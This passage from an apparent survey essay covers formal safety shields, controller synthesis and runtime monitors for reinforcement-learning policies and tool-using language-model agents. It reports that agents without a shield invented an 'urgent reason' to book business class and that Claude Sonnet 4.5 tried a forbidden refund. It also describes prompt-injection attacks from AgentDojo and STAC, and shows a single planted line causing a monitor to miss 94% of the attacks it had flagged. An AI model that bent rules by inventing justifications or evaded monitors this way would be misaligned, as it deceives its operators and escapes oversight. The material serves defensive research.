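Schmitt and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion two months later with newer models and a different procedure. The model reads the specification and writes a circuit in Verilog, a hardware design language. If it judges the specification unrealizable, it writes a circuit for the counterstrategy instead. A model checker then examines every possible run of the circuit. If the checker finds a run that violates the specification, the model receives that run and tries again, at most twice.

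| Approach | Solved without feedback | Solved after two rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| SemML | 1,295 | (not applicable) |
| ltlsynt | 1,297 | (not applicable) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,355 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,467 |

GPT-5.5 with feedback solved 92% of the 1,586 specifications. Without feedback, it solved about 41 of the 57 families at their largest sizes, while the conventional tools solved 19. The model depends on lengthy reasoning, and with reasoning switched off it solved 123 of the 1,586 specifications. Stronger models have appeared since.

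Schmitt and colleagues also asked for designs that work for any number of clients, a problem that no algorithm can solve in general. The models produced designs that passed for 36 to 38 of the 57 families, but the checker could test only particular sizes, so nobody has proved these designs correct for every size.

The results are strong evidence that worst-case complexity need not stop an AI from finding controllers. A circuit that passes the model checker has the same guarantee as one that an algorithm synthesised. Checking controllers is now a tighter limit than finding them, since many of the remaining failures were checks that timed out after ten minutes.

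The method returns one controller that satisfies the specification, but a shield needs the set of all safe actions, or a good part of it, to leave the policy free to choose among them. A single verified controller would serve better as the backup in a Simplex design. To build a shield, an AI could instead propose a formula for the winning region, like the one for the cart, and have a checker test it. The competition problems also consist of on/off signals and logical rules, with no physics, so success on them is only indirect evidence about drones or power grids.

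Other researchers use machine learning inside conventional tools. *SemML* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2025) uses it to guide solving the game, and *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance* (2026) describes a search for recursive programs that favours those to which a language model assigns higher probability. A bad suggestion then slows the tool down but doesn't make its answer wrong.

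### Proofs for 123 libraries

Progress in writing proofs has been faster still. In December 2025, Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* that proofs are one of the best uses for language models, because a proof checker catches their mistakes. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, Claude took 11 days in 2026 to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 129 pages in Andrew Wiles's original, into 13 million lines of computer-checked code. In 2024, mathematicians had begun a multi-year effort to do the same.

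The most relevant result for software is in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), in which researchers at the company and its partner Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found. For comparison, they cite the 20 person-years experts spent verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system.

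The libraries come from a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of semi-random inputs. Claude's proofs show that 239 of the project's test programs exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). A 64-megabyte file has about 500 million bits, so there are far too many possible inputs for any tool to list. The proofs instead reason about inputs in general, as the algebra for the cart does. They are also far too long for anyone to read. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) puts their length at 180 million lines, and *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion.

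The comparison with seL4 somewhat overstates what the new work achieves. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification describes, which is a much stronger property than not crashing. A library can pass the new test and still return wrong answers. The new proofs also concern single-threaded programs on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, while most servers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, announced a proof for a complete x86 program eight days later, with experts guiding the AI. Even so, proofs that only a few specialists could once produce have become feasible for ordinary software.

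### Why cheap proofs are not yet cheap controllers

Software is unusually well suited to proof because its environment model largely exists already. A processor's manual defines what each instruction does, and chip makers design processors to match it. No such manual exists for a hospital or a financial market. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, report in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions.

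The requirement also took almost no work to write. "Does not crash" means the same thing for an image decoder as for a spreadsheet reader, so one definition could serve all 239 test programs. A controller for a chemical plant needs its own specification, which people have to write and audit. Claude could also patch a library when a bug in it made a proof fail. But if a proof about a power grid fails because storms can bring down two lines at once, engineers have to weaken the requirement or build another line.

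Synthesis also differs logically from verification. To prove that a program never crashes, one must show that the run ends well for every input. In synthesis, the question is whether there is a controller that makes the run end well for every response of the environment, and the controller has to keep choosing as the responses arrive. Guess and check reduces the second problem to the first, provided that the AI guesses well. AI may make synthesis easy this way for models that engineers already trust. Writing those models would still take almost as much work, and the checker would still miss errors introduced by simplifying them.

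The claim that AI removes the bottleneck is probably right about proofs, plausible but unproven about controllers for well-modelled systems, and unsupported for open environments. Ammann leaves open how quickly these methods will spread from cybersecurity to other kinds of engineering.

### An experiment that would settle it

A regional power grid would be a good test. A simple model of 50 generators has 100 variables, the angle and speed of each rotor, and dividing each variable into 100 cells gives 10²⁰⁰ states. Engineers at a grid operator would write the model and the specification before the AI team saw either. The AI would then have to deliver a shield and a certificate that an independent checker accepts. A learned policy behind the shield would also have to run the grid about as cheaply as it did without the shield.

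The researchers would repeat this for grids with 5, 10, 20 and 40 generators and record how much computation each one took. If a tool lists states, doubling the number of variables squares the number of states. If the total computation for search and checking rose by only a modest factor with each doubling, the state explosion would no longer be a good reason to doubt shields for systems that engineers can model. If the search stopped finding certificates at around ten variables, or if the only shields to pass the checker blocked most of what the policy proposed, AI would have made proofs easy to produce without making controllers easy to produce.

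The grid test would not show whether synthesis can scale to open environments, because engineers who already understand grids supply its model. A test for open environments would require an AI to write the model too, for a system such as a hospital's drug supply. The model would then have to stay consistent with a year of events that neither the AI nor its auditors had seen.

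## Does the guarantee hold when the model differs from the world?

However easy synthesis becomes, its proofs are about a simplified model, and the real system can behave differently. This difference is called the abstraction gap. No model of a physical system closes it completely, but a proof can still hold for the real system if every error in the model is on the side of caution.

### When a proof carries over

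Let α(x) be the model state that stands for the real state x. If a cart is 4.7 metres from a wall, for example, α might round the distance down to 4. The model is a sound abstraction if it meets two conditions:

1. Whenever an action a can take the real system from x to x′, the model allows a to lead from α(x) to α(x′).
2. Whenever x is a bad state in reality, α(x) is a bad state in the model.

The model must allow everything the real system can do, and every real accident must count as an accident in the model. The model may also allow things that never happen. Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general version of the first condition that also covers random behaviour.

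Under these two conditions, the safety argument for a shield applies to the real system. Suppose α(x) is in the winning region. The shield allows an action only if every state the model can reach by taking it is also in that region. By the first condition, α(x′), the model state for the real outcome x′, is one of those states, so it is in the winning region too. That region contains no bad states, so by the second condition x′ is not an accident. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

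Suppose the cart's model leaves out brake slip. The shield then counts speed 2 at distance 1 as safe, although a single slip there sends the cart into the wall. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply to the slip because the model has no such transition. One missing transition is enough to break the guarantee, and nobody can find it by checking the proof.

### Cutting a continuous world into cells

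Designers who divide continuous speeds and distances into cells must work out which cells the system can reach with each action. The abstraction is sound only if they account for every starting point in a cell, and no algorithm can always compute the reachable cells exactly if the equations of motion contain functions such as sines.

One solution is to compute a region that certainly contains every reachable point. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues found that this worked but did not scale. They instead simulated the action from points in the cell and counted another cell as reachable if at least one simulation ended there. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) presents a tool that automates the method and compresses the resulting shield into a decision tree.

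The simulations are fast, but they don't meet the first condition. If 1% of the starting points in a cell lead to danger, the probability that 100 simulations from random points all miss them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Brorholt and colleagues argue that small errors often make no difference because the cells are coarse anyway. That is a reasonable engineering judgement, but it isn't a proof. Finer cells would shrink the error, but they would require computation that grows steeply with the number of variables.

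### Misreading the state

A shield also requires accurate information about the system's current state. If the cart's sensor may report one unit more than the true distance, the true distance is only guaranteed to be at least the reading minus 1. A cart at speed v needs v(v − 1)/2 units to stop, so the reading has to be at least v(v − 1)/2 + 1. The readings required at speeds 1, 2 and 3 rise from 0, 1 and 3 to 1, 2 and 4.

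This robustness makes the shield block some safe actions. If the cart is at rest and the reading is 1, the shield has to keep it there, even when the reading is correct and the cart could safely roll forward. Storing earlier readings lets the shield allow some of the safe actions it would otherwise block. If the sensor reads 5 and then 4 while the cart is at rest, the true distance must be 4, because the first reading means the distance is 4 or 5 and the second means it is 3 or 4.

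A neural network that interprets camera images has no such fixed limit on its errors. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the network output a set of possible states instead of a single one. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, makes the sets large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

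The test used a simulated wheeled robot in place of an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. Raising the chosen probability from 95% to 99.5% reduced failures but made the sets larger, which more often left the shield with no action to allow. At 95%, the robot completed its run more often than with a shield that used the network's single best estimate, but at higher settings it did so less often because it was very likely to get stuck.

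The chosen probability is an average over situations like those in the calibration data, which Scarbro and colleagues collected by placing the robot at random on the taxiway. A shielded robot visits different places, so the average may no longer hold. The researchers leave a guarantee for those places to future work.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids this problem by estimating the network's error rates separately for each true state. A new policy changes how often the aircraft is in each state, but not how often the network misreads a given state. Since the estimates come from limited data, each is a range, and the shield tracks every belief about the state that fits these ranges.

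In their worked example, the shield starts out 40 to 60% sure that the system is in state 1 and not state 2. The network then gives an output that it produces 70 to 90% of the time in state 1 and 20 to 40% of the time in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the lowest probability of state 1 that fits these figures is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7/13,

or about 54%. The highest is about 87%. If an action is safe only in state 1, a shield that requires 50% certainty allows it and one that requires 60% blocks it.

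The method made the system safer than existing shields did in four simulated tasks, but the version with a guarantee was too slow for the largest models. The error rates for each state may also change after deployment, for example in fog that was absent from the training images.

### Acting on old information

Because of sensor and network delays, a shield may have to check an action against an out-of-date state. Delay alone does not affect the basic cart, because the shield can calculate the present state from the old one and the actions since, but it matters once the environment can respond in more than one way.

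*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) builds the worst possible delay into the safety game. In one of its driving-simulator tests, a reckless car approaches pedestrians, who can move 1 metre in any direction during each half-second step. After a delay of three steps, a pedestrian may be 3 metres from where the car last detected them. The shield allows an action only if it is safe for every position the pedestrian could have reached.

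Longer delays made the shield brake earlier. They also raised the time needed to compute the shield, from 0.8 seconds without a delay to 119 seconds with a delay of three steps. The car never violated the specification. The researchers had deliberately made the model pessimistic by overestimating the car's acceleration and underestimating its braking. Even so, rounding to cells occasionally led to a state in which the shield had no action to allow.

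### Probabilities estimated from data

Designers usually have to estimate the probabilities that a probabilistic shield relies on. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) compute a range for each probability and build a shield that keeps the risk below the limit even if an adversary chooses the values within those ranges. The limit therefore also holds in the real system if every range contains the true value, which the method ensured with 95% confidence in the experiments.

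In three kinds of simulated environment, including a version of Pac-Man, the robust shields kept to the limit. Shields built from single best estimates often exceeded it when data were limited, even though the policies behind them earned high rewards. The robust shields were more cautious, and with very few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With up to 20,000 samples per action in each state, rewards came close to those achieved with the exact model.

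These shields also avoid the conflict that Heck and colleagues proved between enforcing a risk limit and leaving every safe policy unchanged. They do this by requiring the policy to declare in advance how it will divide the permitted risk among the possible next states. In the coin-toss example, the policy would have to commit before the toss to using the dangerous door in only one of the two rooms.

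Koenighofer and colleagues note that if there are too few data to estimate probabilities, designers can leave the probabilities out and treat the environment as an opponent in a safety game. But they still need a complete list of possible outcomes, which data can't supply. If the cart brakes 1,000 times without slipping, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of a slip still runs from 0 to about 0.37%, so a shield that forbids all risk has to keep the cart parked.

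Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe a common workaround of assuming that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. If the minimum is 1% and slips are possible, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 trials is about 1 in 23,000, so a designer who sees none can rule them out. However, an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance would violate the assumption.

### Effects with no place in the model

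Some errors involve things the model doesn't describe at all. In the Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly reads certain rows of a memory chip until electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows. Every read is permitted, and a model of the software has no transition in which reading one part of memory changes another. Dickson's and Hatfield-Dodds's doubts about modelling bodies and societies mostly concern omissions of this kind.

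For models based on physics, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the specification require the system to stay within the conditions where the theory is known to be accurate. An engineer could similarly allow the cart to run only on a dry track. This works if the designers know which conditions matter and the system can measure them. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, so designers should assume that conditions will change.

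### Small errors over many steps

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for a model that is probably but not certainly right. If the model is wrong at each step with probability at most e, whatever has happened before, then it is right at all of the first n steps with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ. A property proved for n steps holds in reality with at least this probability, because the proof applies as long as the model is right.

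The table shows the bound for a controller that makes ten decisions a second.

| Error rate e | 100 steps (10 seconds) | 10,000 steps (17 minutes) | 1,000,000 steps (28 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.37 | Almost 0 |
| 1 in a million | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.999999 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |

An error rate of 0.0001 per step reduces the guaranteed probability of safety to about 0.37 over 10,000 steps. The system may be much safer than that in practice, because most errors in a model don't cause an accident, but the proof no longer shows that it is.

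### When the policy goes where the model is wrong

The bound requires e to hold after every sequence of events that the policy can cause. An error rate measured on past data is an average over the situations that earlier policies reached, and a new policy may reach others.

Suppose a warehouse floor has 10,000 cells, and one is oily but the model treats it as dry. A cart that wanders evenly over the floor crosses the oil on one step in 10,000. A trained policy learns the shortest route between two shelves, which runs through the oily cell, so it crosses the oil once in every 100-step trip. The model is then wrong 100 times as often as it was for the wandering cart, even though the policy has no information about the oil or the shield.

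A policy that pursues reward can run into the model's dangerous errors more often than it would by chance. The shield blocks some profitable actions that are safe, because the model overstates their danger, and allows some that are unsafe, because the model understates it. The profitable actions that remain are therefore more likely than average to be ones whose danger the model understates, and a more capable policy is better at finding them.

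However, a crash usually lowers the policy's reward, so a policy that trains in the real system should learn to avoid errors that hurt its own score. The errors to worry about are those that harm others without lowering its score, and those that the training simulator shares with the shield's model.

Separate error rates for each state don't fully solve the problem. If a network misreads the centre line mainly when the sun is low, a policy that can choose when to taxi can raise the error rate in every state.

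The experiments above give only indirect evidence about this effect. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found that policies behind shields with slightly wrong probabilities earned high rewards and broke risk limits, as one would expect. But they did not compare weaker and stronger policies behind the same faulty shield, and their safety figures come from 15 test episodes for each of three training runs. Scarbro and colleagues computed what would happen if the robot always took the most harmful action the shield allowed. Their analysis covers policies of any ability, but only the perception errors they had already measured. In the Seaquest test by Georgescu and colleagues, fixed shields almost always failed when oxygen fell faster than the model assumed. That error was large and hard to avoid, so the policy did not have to search for it.

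The argument that optimisation makes model errors more common is strong because its only assumption is that the reward is sometimes higher where the model is wrong. These experiments were not designed to measure how quickly the effect grows with a policy's ability.

### Bounds that hold everywhere

The most convincing way to handle model error is to replace average error rates with error bounds that hold in every state and for every action. If the bounds are correct, a policy can't defeat the guarantee by steering into states where the model is inaccurate. Conservative over-approximation uses such bounds, as does Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal to model people by the set of things they might do.

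The driving simulation shows how easily such a set can be too small. Its pedestrians move 1 metre per half-second, or 2 metres per second, and a running child is faster. Raising the limit to 5 metres per second would include the child, but the shield would then have to brake much earlier for every pedestrian.

Data can also support bounds of this kind. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, assume that the probability of each outcome is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, with unknown weights. Their algorithm works as follows:

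1. It estimates from data the probability that the system can stay safe for a given number of steps from each state.
2. It subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, which is larger where there are few data, and another for rounding states to a grid.
3. It keeps only the states for which the reduced estimate is still high enough, and repeats the calculation on the smaller set until no more states drop out.
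4. It checks the final set against fresh data.

The allowance for uncertainty covers all states and actions at once, so heading for an unexplored area doesn't help a policy get past the shield. A similar problem arises in building the shield, because a search for a large safe set tends to favour states that look safe by chance. The last step therefore checks the set against data that played no part in the search and are free of this bias. The designer chooses a small upper limit on the probability that an unsafe set passes this check.

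Hashimoto and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. With each of two learning algorithms, 9 of 30 training runs stayed within the safety limits throughout when the car had no shield, and all 30 did when it had one. With the shield, one algorithm reached the goal in 28 runs instead of 23. The other reached it in 20 instead of 23, probably because the shield blocked some of the fast movements needed for the climb.

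The car's state has only two variables, and the true failure rate could be almost 10% even after 30 safe runs. The researchers also set the allowance for uncertainty with a tuning parameter instead of the theoretical confidence level, so the experiment tests the method more than its guarantee. Above all, the designer has to supply the right features. If the features leave out whatever makes the brakes slip, more data won't correct the mistake.

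Learned world models could relax this requirement. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest weighting many candidate models by the evidence, as Bengio's guardrail does. This should make a system less likely to be confidently wrong in a new situation. They add that sampling can estimate the remaining error, and that more computation reduces it. However, the estimate becomes exact only with unlimited computation, so it is not yet a bound, and the candidates still have to include a model close enough to the truth.

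Some shields may also tolerate modest model errors without any formal bound. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) reports that its shield, which simulates a few steps ahead, was robust to differences such as those between simulation and reality. The tests used grid worlds, so they are weak evidence about physical systems.

### Checking the assumptions during operation

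Ammann's reply to Dickson included a monitor that hands control to a backup when the model's predictions fail. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same, and add that switching a system off isn't always safe, since a moving car still needs a driver. In their driving example, the backup has its own model, which makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings. A backup that relied on the same assumptions as the main controller could fail at the same moment.

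A monitor detects an error only after it has happened, so the system also needs enough margin to survive the first error. Suppose the cart's shield assumes perfect brakes, and a monitor checks whether the cart slows down as expected. At speed 2 and distance 1, the first slip causes a crash before the monitor can respond. With the longer distances calculated earlier for brakes that slip at most once, the cart survives the first slip. The monitor then raises an alarm, and the cart can stop as long as the brakes grip after that.

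They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must shut down or enter a safe mode unless it passes verification again. With an error rate of 0.0001, the bound for a period of 100 steps is 0.99. But 100 such periods add up to the same 10,000 steps as before, so the overall bound is still 0.37 unless the checks between periods detect errors and lead to corrections.

Monitors also miss anything they don't measure. If a policy loses reward whenever an alarm interrupts it, training will favour behaviour that sets off fewer alarms, including behaviour that exploits errors the monitor cannot detect.

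### Planting errors on purpose

Researchers could measure the effect of optimisation directly by planting errors in a shield's model. They would build an accurate simulator of, say, a warehouse, and give the shield a model with several known errors, such as leaving out an oily patch or a sensor's blind spot. They would then train policies of increasing ability behind the same shield. In some runs, exploiting an error would raise the reward, and in others it would make no difference. The main result would be how often each policy encountered an error, compared with a policy that acted at random.

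If that ratio stayed close to one even for the strongest policies, average error rates would be good enough for practical use. If it rose as policies became more capable, only bounds that hold everywhere would count as guarantees for capable AI. The researchers could then repeat the test with robust shields and monitors to see whether these kept accidents below the stated limit while still allowing most useful actions.

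Operators can compare every real transition of a deployed system with what the model allows. If the steps are independent, about 3 million without a mismatch would show with 95% confidence that the mismatch rate is below one in a million. At ten decisions a second, this takes about three and a half days. The result would apply only to that policy under those conditions, so operators would have to restart the count after each retraining.

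## Do shields work around language-model agents?

A language-model agent usually acts through tool calls, which a shield can control. The model writes a structured request, such as refund(order 51, credit card), and ordinary software carries it out. The shield can check the request's name and arguments without interpreting the model's reasoning, and can block the request before the software executes it. The software can also log every request and result, which gives the shield a history to work from.

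Usually, though, there is no environment model. Engineers know how far a cart rolls while it brakes, but nobody has a comparable model of how customers, colleagues and web pages respond to an agent. Most guards therefore enforce rules on the sequence of calls instead of solving a game against the environment.

For many rules, checking only the next call is enough. An agent can always obey "never issue a refund before verifying the customer's identity" by issuing no refunds, so the winning region is every history without a violation. By contrast, a cart moving fast near a wall may already be unable to avoid a crash.

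Solving the game matters again when the agent has duties. Suppose it must eventually close every refund case it opens, and closing a case requires a supervisor's approval. If the supervisor refuses, the agent cannot follow both rules. A guard built by solving the game would stop the agent from opening the case in the first place, unless the designers had assumed that the supervisor always approves eventually.

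Guards for agents differ in how much they take into account:

- A **filter** judges each call by itself, for instance by the tool's name or the amount of money.
- A **monitor** also tracks the history and blocks a call that breaks a rule in light of earlier calls.
- A **synthesized shield** comes from solving a game in advance, so it can also block a call that would make a later violation unavoidable.

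### Agent-C, one call at a time

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor called Agent-C. Developers write rules in a small language with operators such as Before and After, and Agent-C translates the rules and the agent's history into logical formulas. Before each tool call, a solver checks whether the history and the proposed call can be continued in some way that satisfies every rule. If they cannot, the model has to write a different call.

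Suppose an online shop has two rules for refunds. The agent must first identify the customer by email address, and the money must go to the original payment method or a gift card. The first rule becomes:

for every step t with refund(o, m), there is an earlier step s with find_user(e) whose output is the owner of order o.

A customer who paid for order 51 by credit card now asks for a refund to PayPal.

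1. The agent immediately proposes refund(51, PayPal). The history is empty, and no continuation can add an earlier lookup. The solver finds the formulas unsatisfiable, so Agent-C discards the call.
2. The agent proposes find_user with the customer's email address. No rule restricts this call, so it runs and returns the customer's identifier.
3. The agent proposes refund(51, PayPal) again. Agent-C queries the shop's database and finds that the customer owns the order, which satisfies the first rule. But the order was paid for by credit card, so the call breaks the second rule and Agent-C discards it.
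4. The agent proposes refund(51, credit card). Both rules hold and the refund goes through.

In a similar test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the PayPal refund even though its instructions contained the policy. With Agent-C in place, it refused and passed the case to a human.

Agent-C can intervene while the model is still writing. With an open model, it has access to the probabilities of the possible next words, so it can rewind to the start of a rejected call and make the same mistake less likely on the next attempt. Providers of closed models do not expose all these probabilities, so Agent-C has to request a whole new call instead. If the attempts run out, the agent receives an error message and no tool runs.

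The solver needs only one compliant continuation, and it can choose the environment's responses in that continuation as well as the agent's calls. In the supervisor example, it would let the agent open the case because the supervisor might approve. If the supervisor refused, Agent-C would then block the agent from closing the case, and the session would end with an error and the case still open. The proof that whole sessions satisfy the rules covers only those that end normally.

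Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks with simulated customers. In the table, a completed task counts only if the agent also followed the policy.

| Agent and domain | Followed the policy: alone | With Agent-C | Completed the task: alone | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93% | 100% | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70% | 100% | 42% | 44% |
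| GPT-5, retail | 92% | 100% | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71% | 100% | 38% | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 38% | 100% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35% | 100% | 17% | 36% |

With Qwen3-32B, an open model, the average time per task rose from 333 to 480 seconds. In 34 further tasks, the customer tried to get the agent to do something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in 7 of them without Agent-C and in none with it.

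### What perfect safety means here

Kamath and colleagues describe these results as perfect safety, with 100% conformance and 0% harm. Both figures depend on the written rules. A task counts as harmful only if the agent broke those rules and achieved the harmful goal, so 100% conformance means 0% harm by definition.

An agent can follow the shop's policy exactly and still disclose a customer's orders to an impostor. The policy lets the agent confirm a customer's identity by email address, or by name and postcode, so an impostor who knows the customer's email address can pass the check.

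Translating the policy into logic adds another gap. The policy allows refunds to an *existing* gift card, which the paper defines as one in the customer's account, but the printed formula only checks that the payment identifier contains the text "gift_card". It would accept somebody else's gift card unless the refund tool or another rule caught the error.

Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the data its rules depend on. If another program changes an order between the check and the refund, the check may no longer be valid.

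### Contracts for agents and their surroundings

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents another monitor, ContrAgent, whose contracts separate the agent's obligations from assumptions about the environment. A contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and require the agent to keep refunds within the authorised limit. If something goes wrong, the operator can tell whether the service or the agent was at fault. ContrAgent stores only what each contract still requires, so the time needed to check a call doesn't grow with the history.

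The test used SOPBench, in which agents must follow written procedures in seven customer-service domains. The procedures permit some tasks and forbid others. The agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was given 40 tasks per domain.

| Approach | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks prevented | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | (baseline) |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
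| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The agent with the procedure in its prompt prevented most forbidden tasks but also refused many permitted ones, especially when the procedure was long. It completed 87% of permitted tasks with one or two constraints and 18% of those with ten or more. ContrAgent's completion rate never fell below 77%. With a weaker model, the prompted agent prevented only 45% of forbidden tasks. ContrAgent still prevented 98%, but its completion rate on permitted tasks fell to 68%.

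The guard's reliability did not depend on the agent's ability, which is good evidence for checking rules outside the model. ContrAgent prevented 100% of forbidden tasks in six of the seven domains, but the written procedure alone determined which tasks were forbidden. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent grew out of.

A duty with no deadline, such as sending a confirmation after each refund, is a liveness property, so ContrAgent cannot enforce it by blocking calls. Instead, it reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent still doesn't send the confirmation.

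### A synthesized shield for office procedures

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these systems that solves a game. It applies the templates from *Follow the STARs* to manuals for tasks such as booking travel. A group of language models translates the manual into temporal logic and separate rules for the calls' arguments. A synthesis tool then builds a game in which the agent chooses a call and the environment chooses its result, such as a confirmed or failed booking. The resulting template marks which calls are unsafe in each situation and which would make progress.

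The environment model is therefore small. It covers only the possible tool results that the manual's rules depend on, and leaves out what happens in the world afterwards. This is enough to find dead ends in a procedure, but not to predict whether a booking will harm anyone.

In the paper's main example, an agent must book a trip from Toronto to Chicago. The manual requires a distance check before any booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only for an urgent reason when no economy seat is available. The agent first tries to book a train, and MENTOR blocks the call and suggests checking the distance. The distance is 700 km, so a flight is allowed. The agent then requests business class, and MENTOR suggests the same flight in economy. MENTOR also blocks the call that ends the task until a booking succeeds.

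These suggestions matter because an agent can get stuck when a guard only blocks its actions. On a similar task, the rule-based guard AgentSpec blocked a business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative. In 5 runs, the agent never booked a flight. Agents without a shield often invented an urgent reason.

The main test measured the share of tasks an agent completed correctly, following the manual, in all five attempts. Across four domains, MENTOR raised this share from 21–62% to 40–77% for GPT-5.4 mini, and from 23–64% to 26–72% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Anand and colleagues call the added time per call negligible. Synthesis happens once per manual, and labelling text during operation cost at most 1.2 US cents per task.

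The results fall well short of 100% for several reasons. Nothing guarantees that the logic matches the manual, and the agent may not follow the suggestions. In these four domains, MENTOR also let the agent end a task after 25 tool calls, even if duties remained.

The shield also depends on a second language model to convert requests and free-text results into labels, so a mislabelled message causes the same kind of error as a misclassified obstacle. In one domain, an agent using Qwen3 succeeded in all three attempts on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 supplied the labels. When Llama 3.1 supplied them, the agent did so on only 2% of tasks, far below its result without a shield.

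### Replaying recorded attacks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor on recorded runs from two collections, AgentDojo and STAC. They did not run an agent or block anything. In AgentDojo, attackers plant text in emails or other tool results to try to take over an agent. In STAC, a series of harmless-looking tool calls leads to a harmful one.

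The monitor used five general rules that require approval before risky actions, such as deleting data or sending money. It flagged 71.8% of the 483 STAC attacks and 70.1% of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. It also flagged 29.3% of ordinary runs, which would be far too many for automatic blocking. In 52% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the alarm came before the last harmful call, early enough for a person to step in.

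The false alarms arose mainly because none of the 6,899 recorded AgentDojo runs contains an approval. The user sends one message and has no further turn, so a rule that requires approval flags every risky action. In practice, the monitor worked as a filter, and a list of keywords would have given the same results.

A better rule used the history, flagging a payment only if the payee had never appeared in earlier account data. In the banking tasks, this cut false alarms from 44% to 24% of ordinary runs but also lowered detection of successful attacks from 79% to 70%.

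But an attacker can sometimes write to that history. When Kekatos and colleagues added one line that made the attacker's account look like a known payee, the monitor missed 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. They fixed this by trusting a payee only if the name came from a lookup the agent had actually made. The planted line then never worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. This result applies only to the kind of attack they tested, and an attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still get through. The original and fixed monitors gave identical results on recordings without planted lines, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the weakness.

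### The price of blocking

Dantas and colleagues consider monitoring during operation the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but they found that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. They highlight a τ-bench study in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They call this loss of task success the verifier tax. Blocked agents often found another unsafe route. Like the filter on the health chatbot, a guard with a high blocking rate gives little protection against an agent that keeps trying.

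Agent-C and ContrAgent barely reduced agents' task success, probably in part because they enforced fairly complete sets of rules, which closed off many of the other unsafe routes. Their error messages also helped agents find permitted routes. Agent-C's scores also benefit from how Kamath and colleagues count success. A task completed in breach of the policy scores nothing even without the guard, so blocking it doesn't lower the score.

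The evidence on both sides is still thin. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. They also found no approach that was sound, complete and scalable while also capturing the meaning of the requirements and preserving the agent's usefulness.

### Harm inside permitted calls

A rule can restrict who receives an email much more easily than what the email communicates. If an agent is allowed to email a colleague, it can send a false sales figure or bad medical advice without breaking any rule about recipients.

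This limit appeared when Xiao and colleagues replayed AgentDojo attacks through ContrAgent. On GPT-4o, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, while the agent completed almost as many ordinary tasks as before. Across all 22 models tested, 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent, and others worked through its written reply. The remaining 18% used calls whose arguments were all legitimate. The results also depended on a list of legitimate recipients and targets drawn partly from the benchmark's own solutions. A real company would have to compile that list itself.

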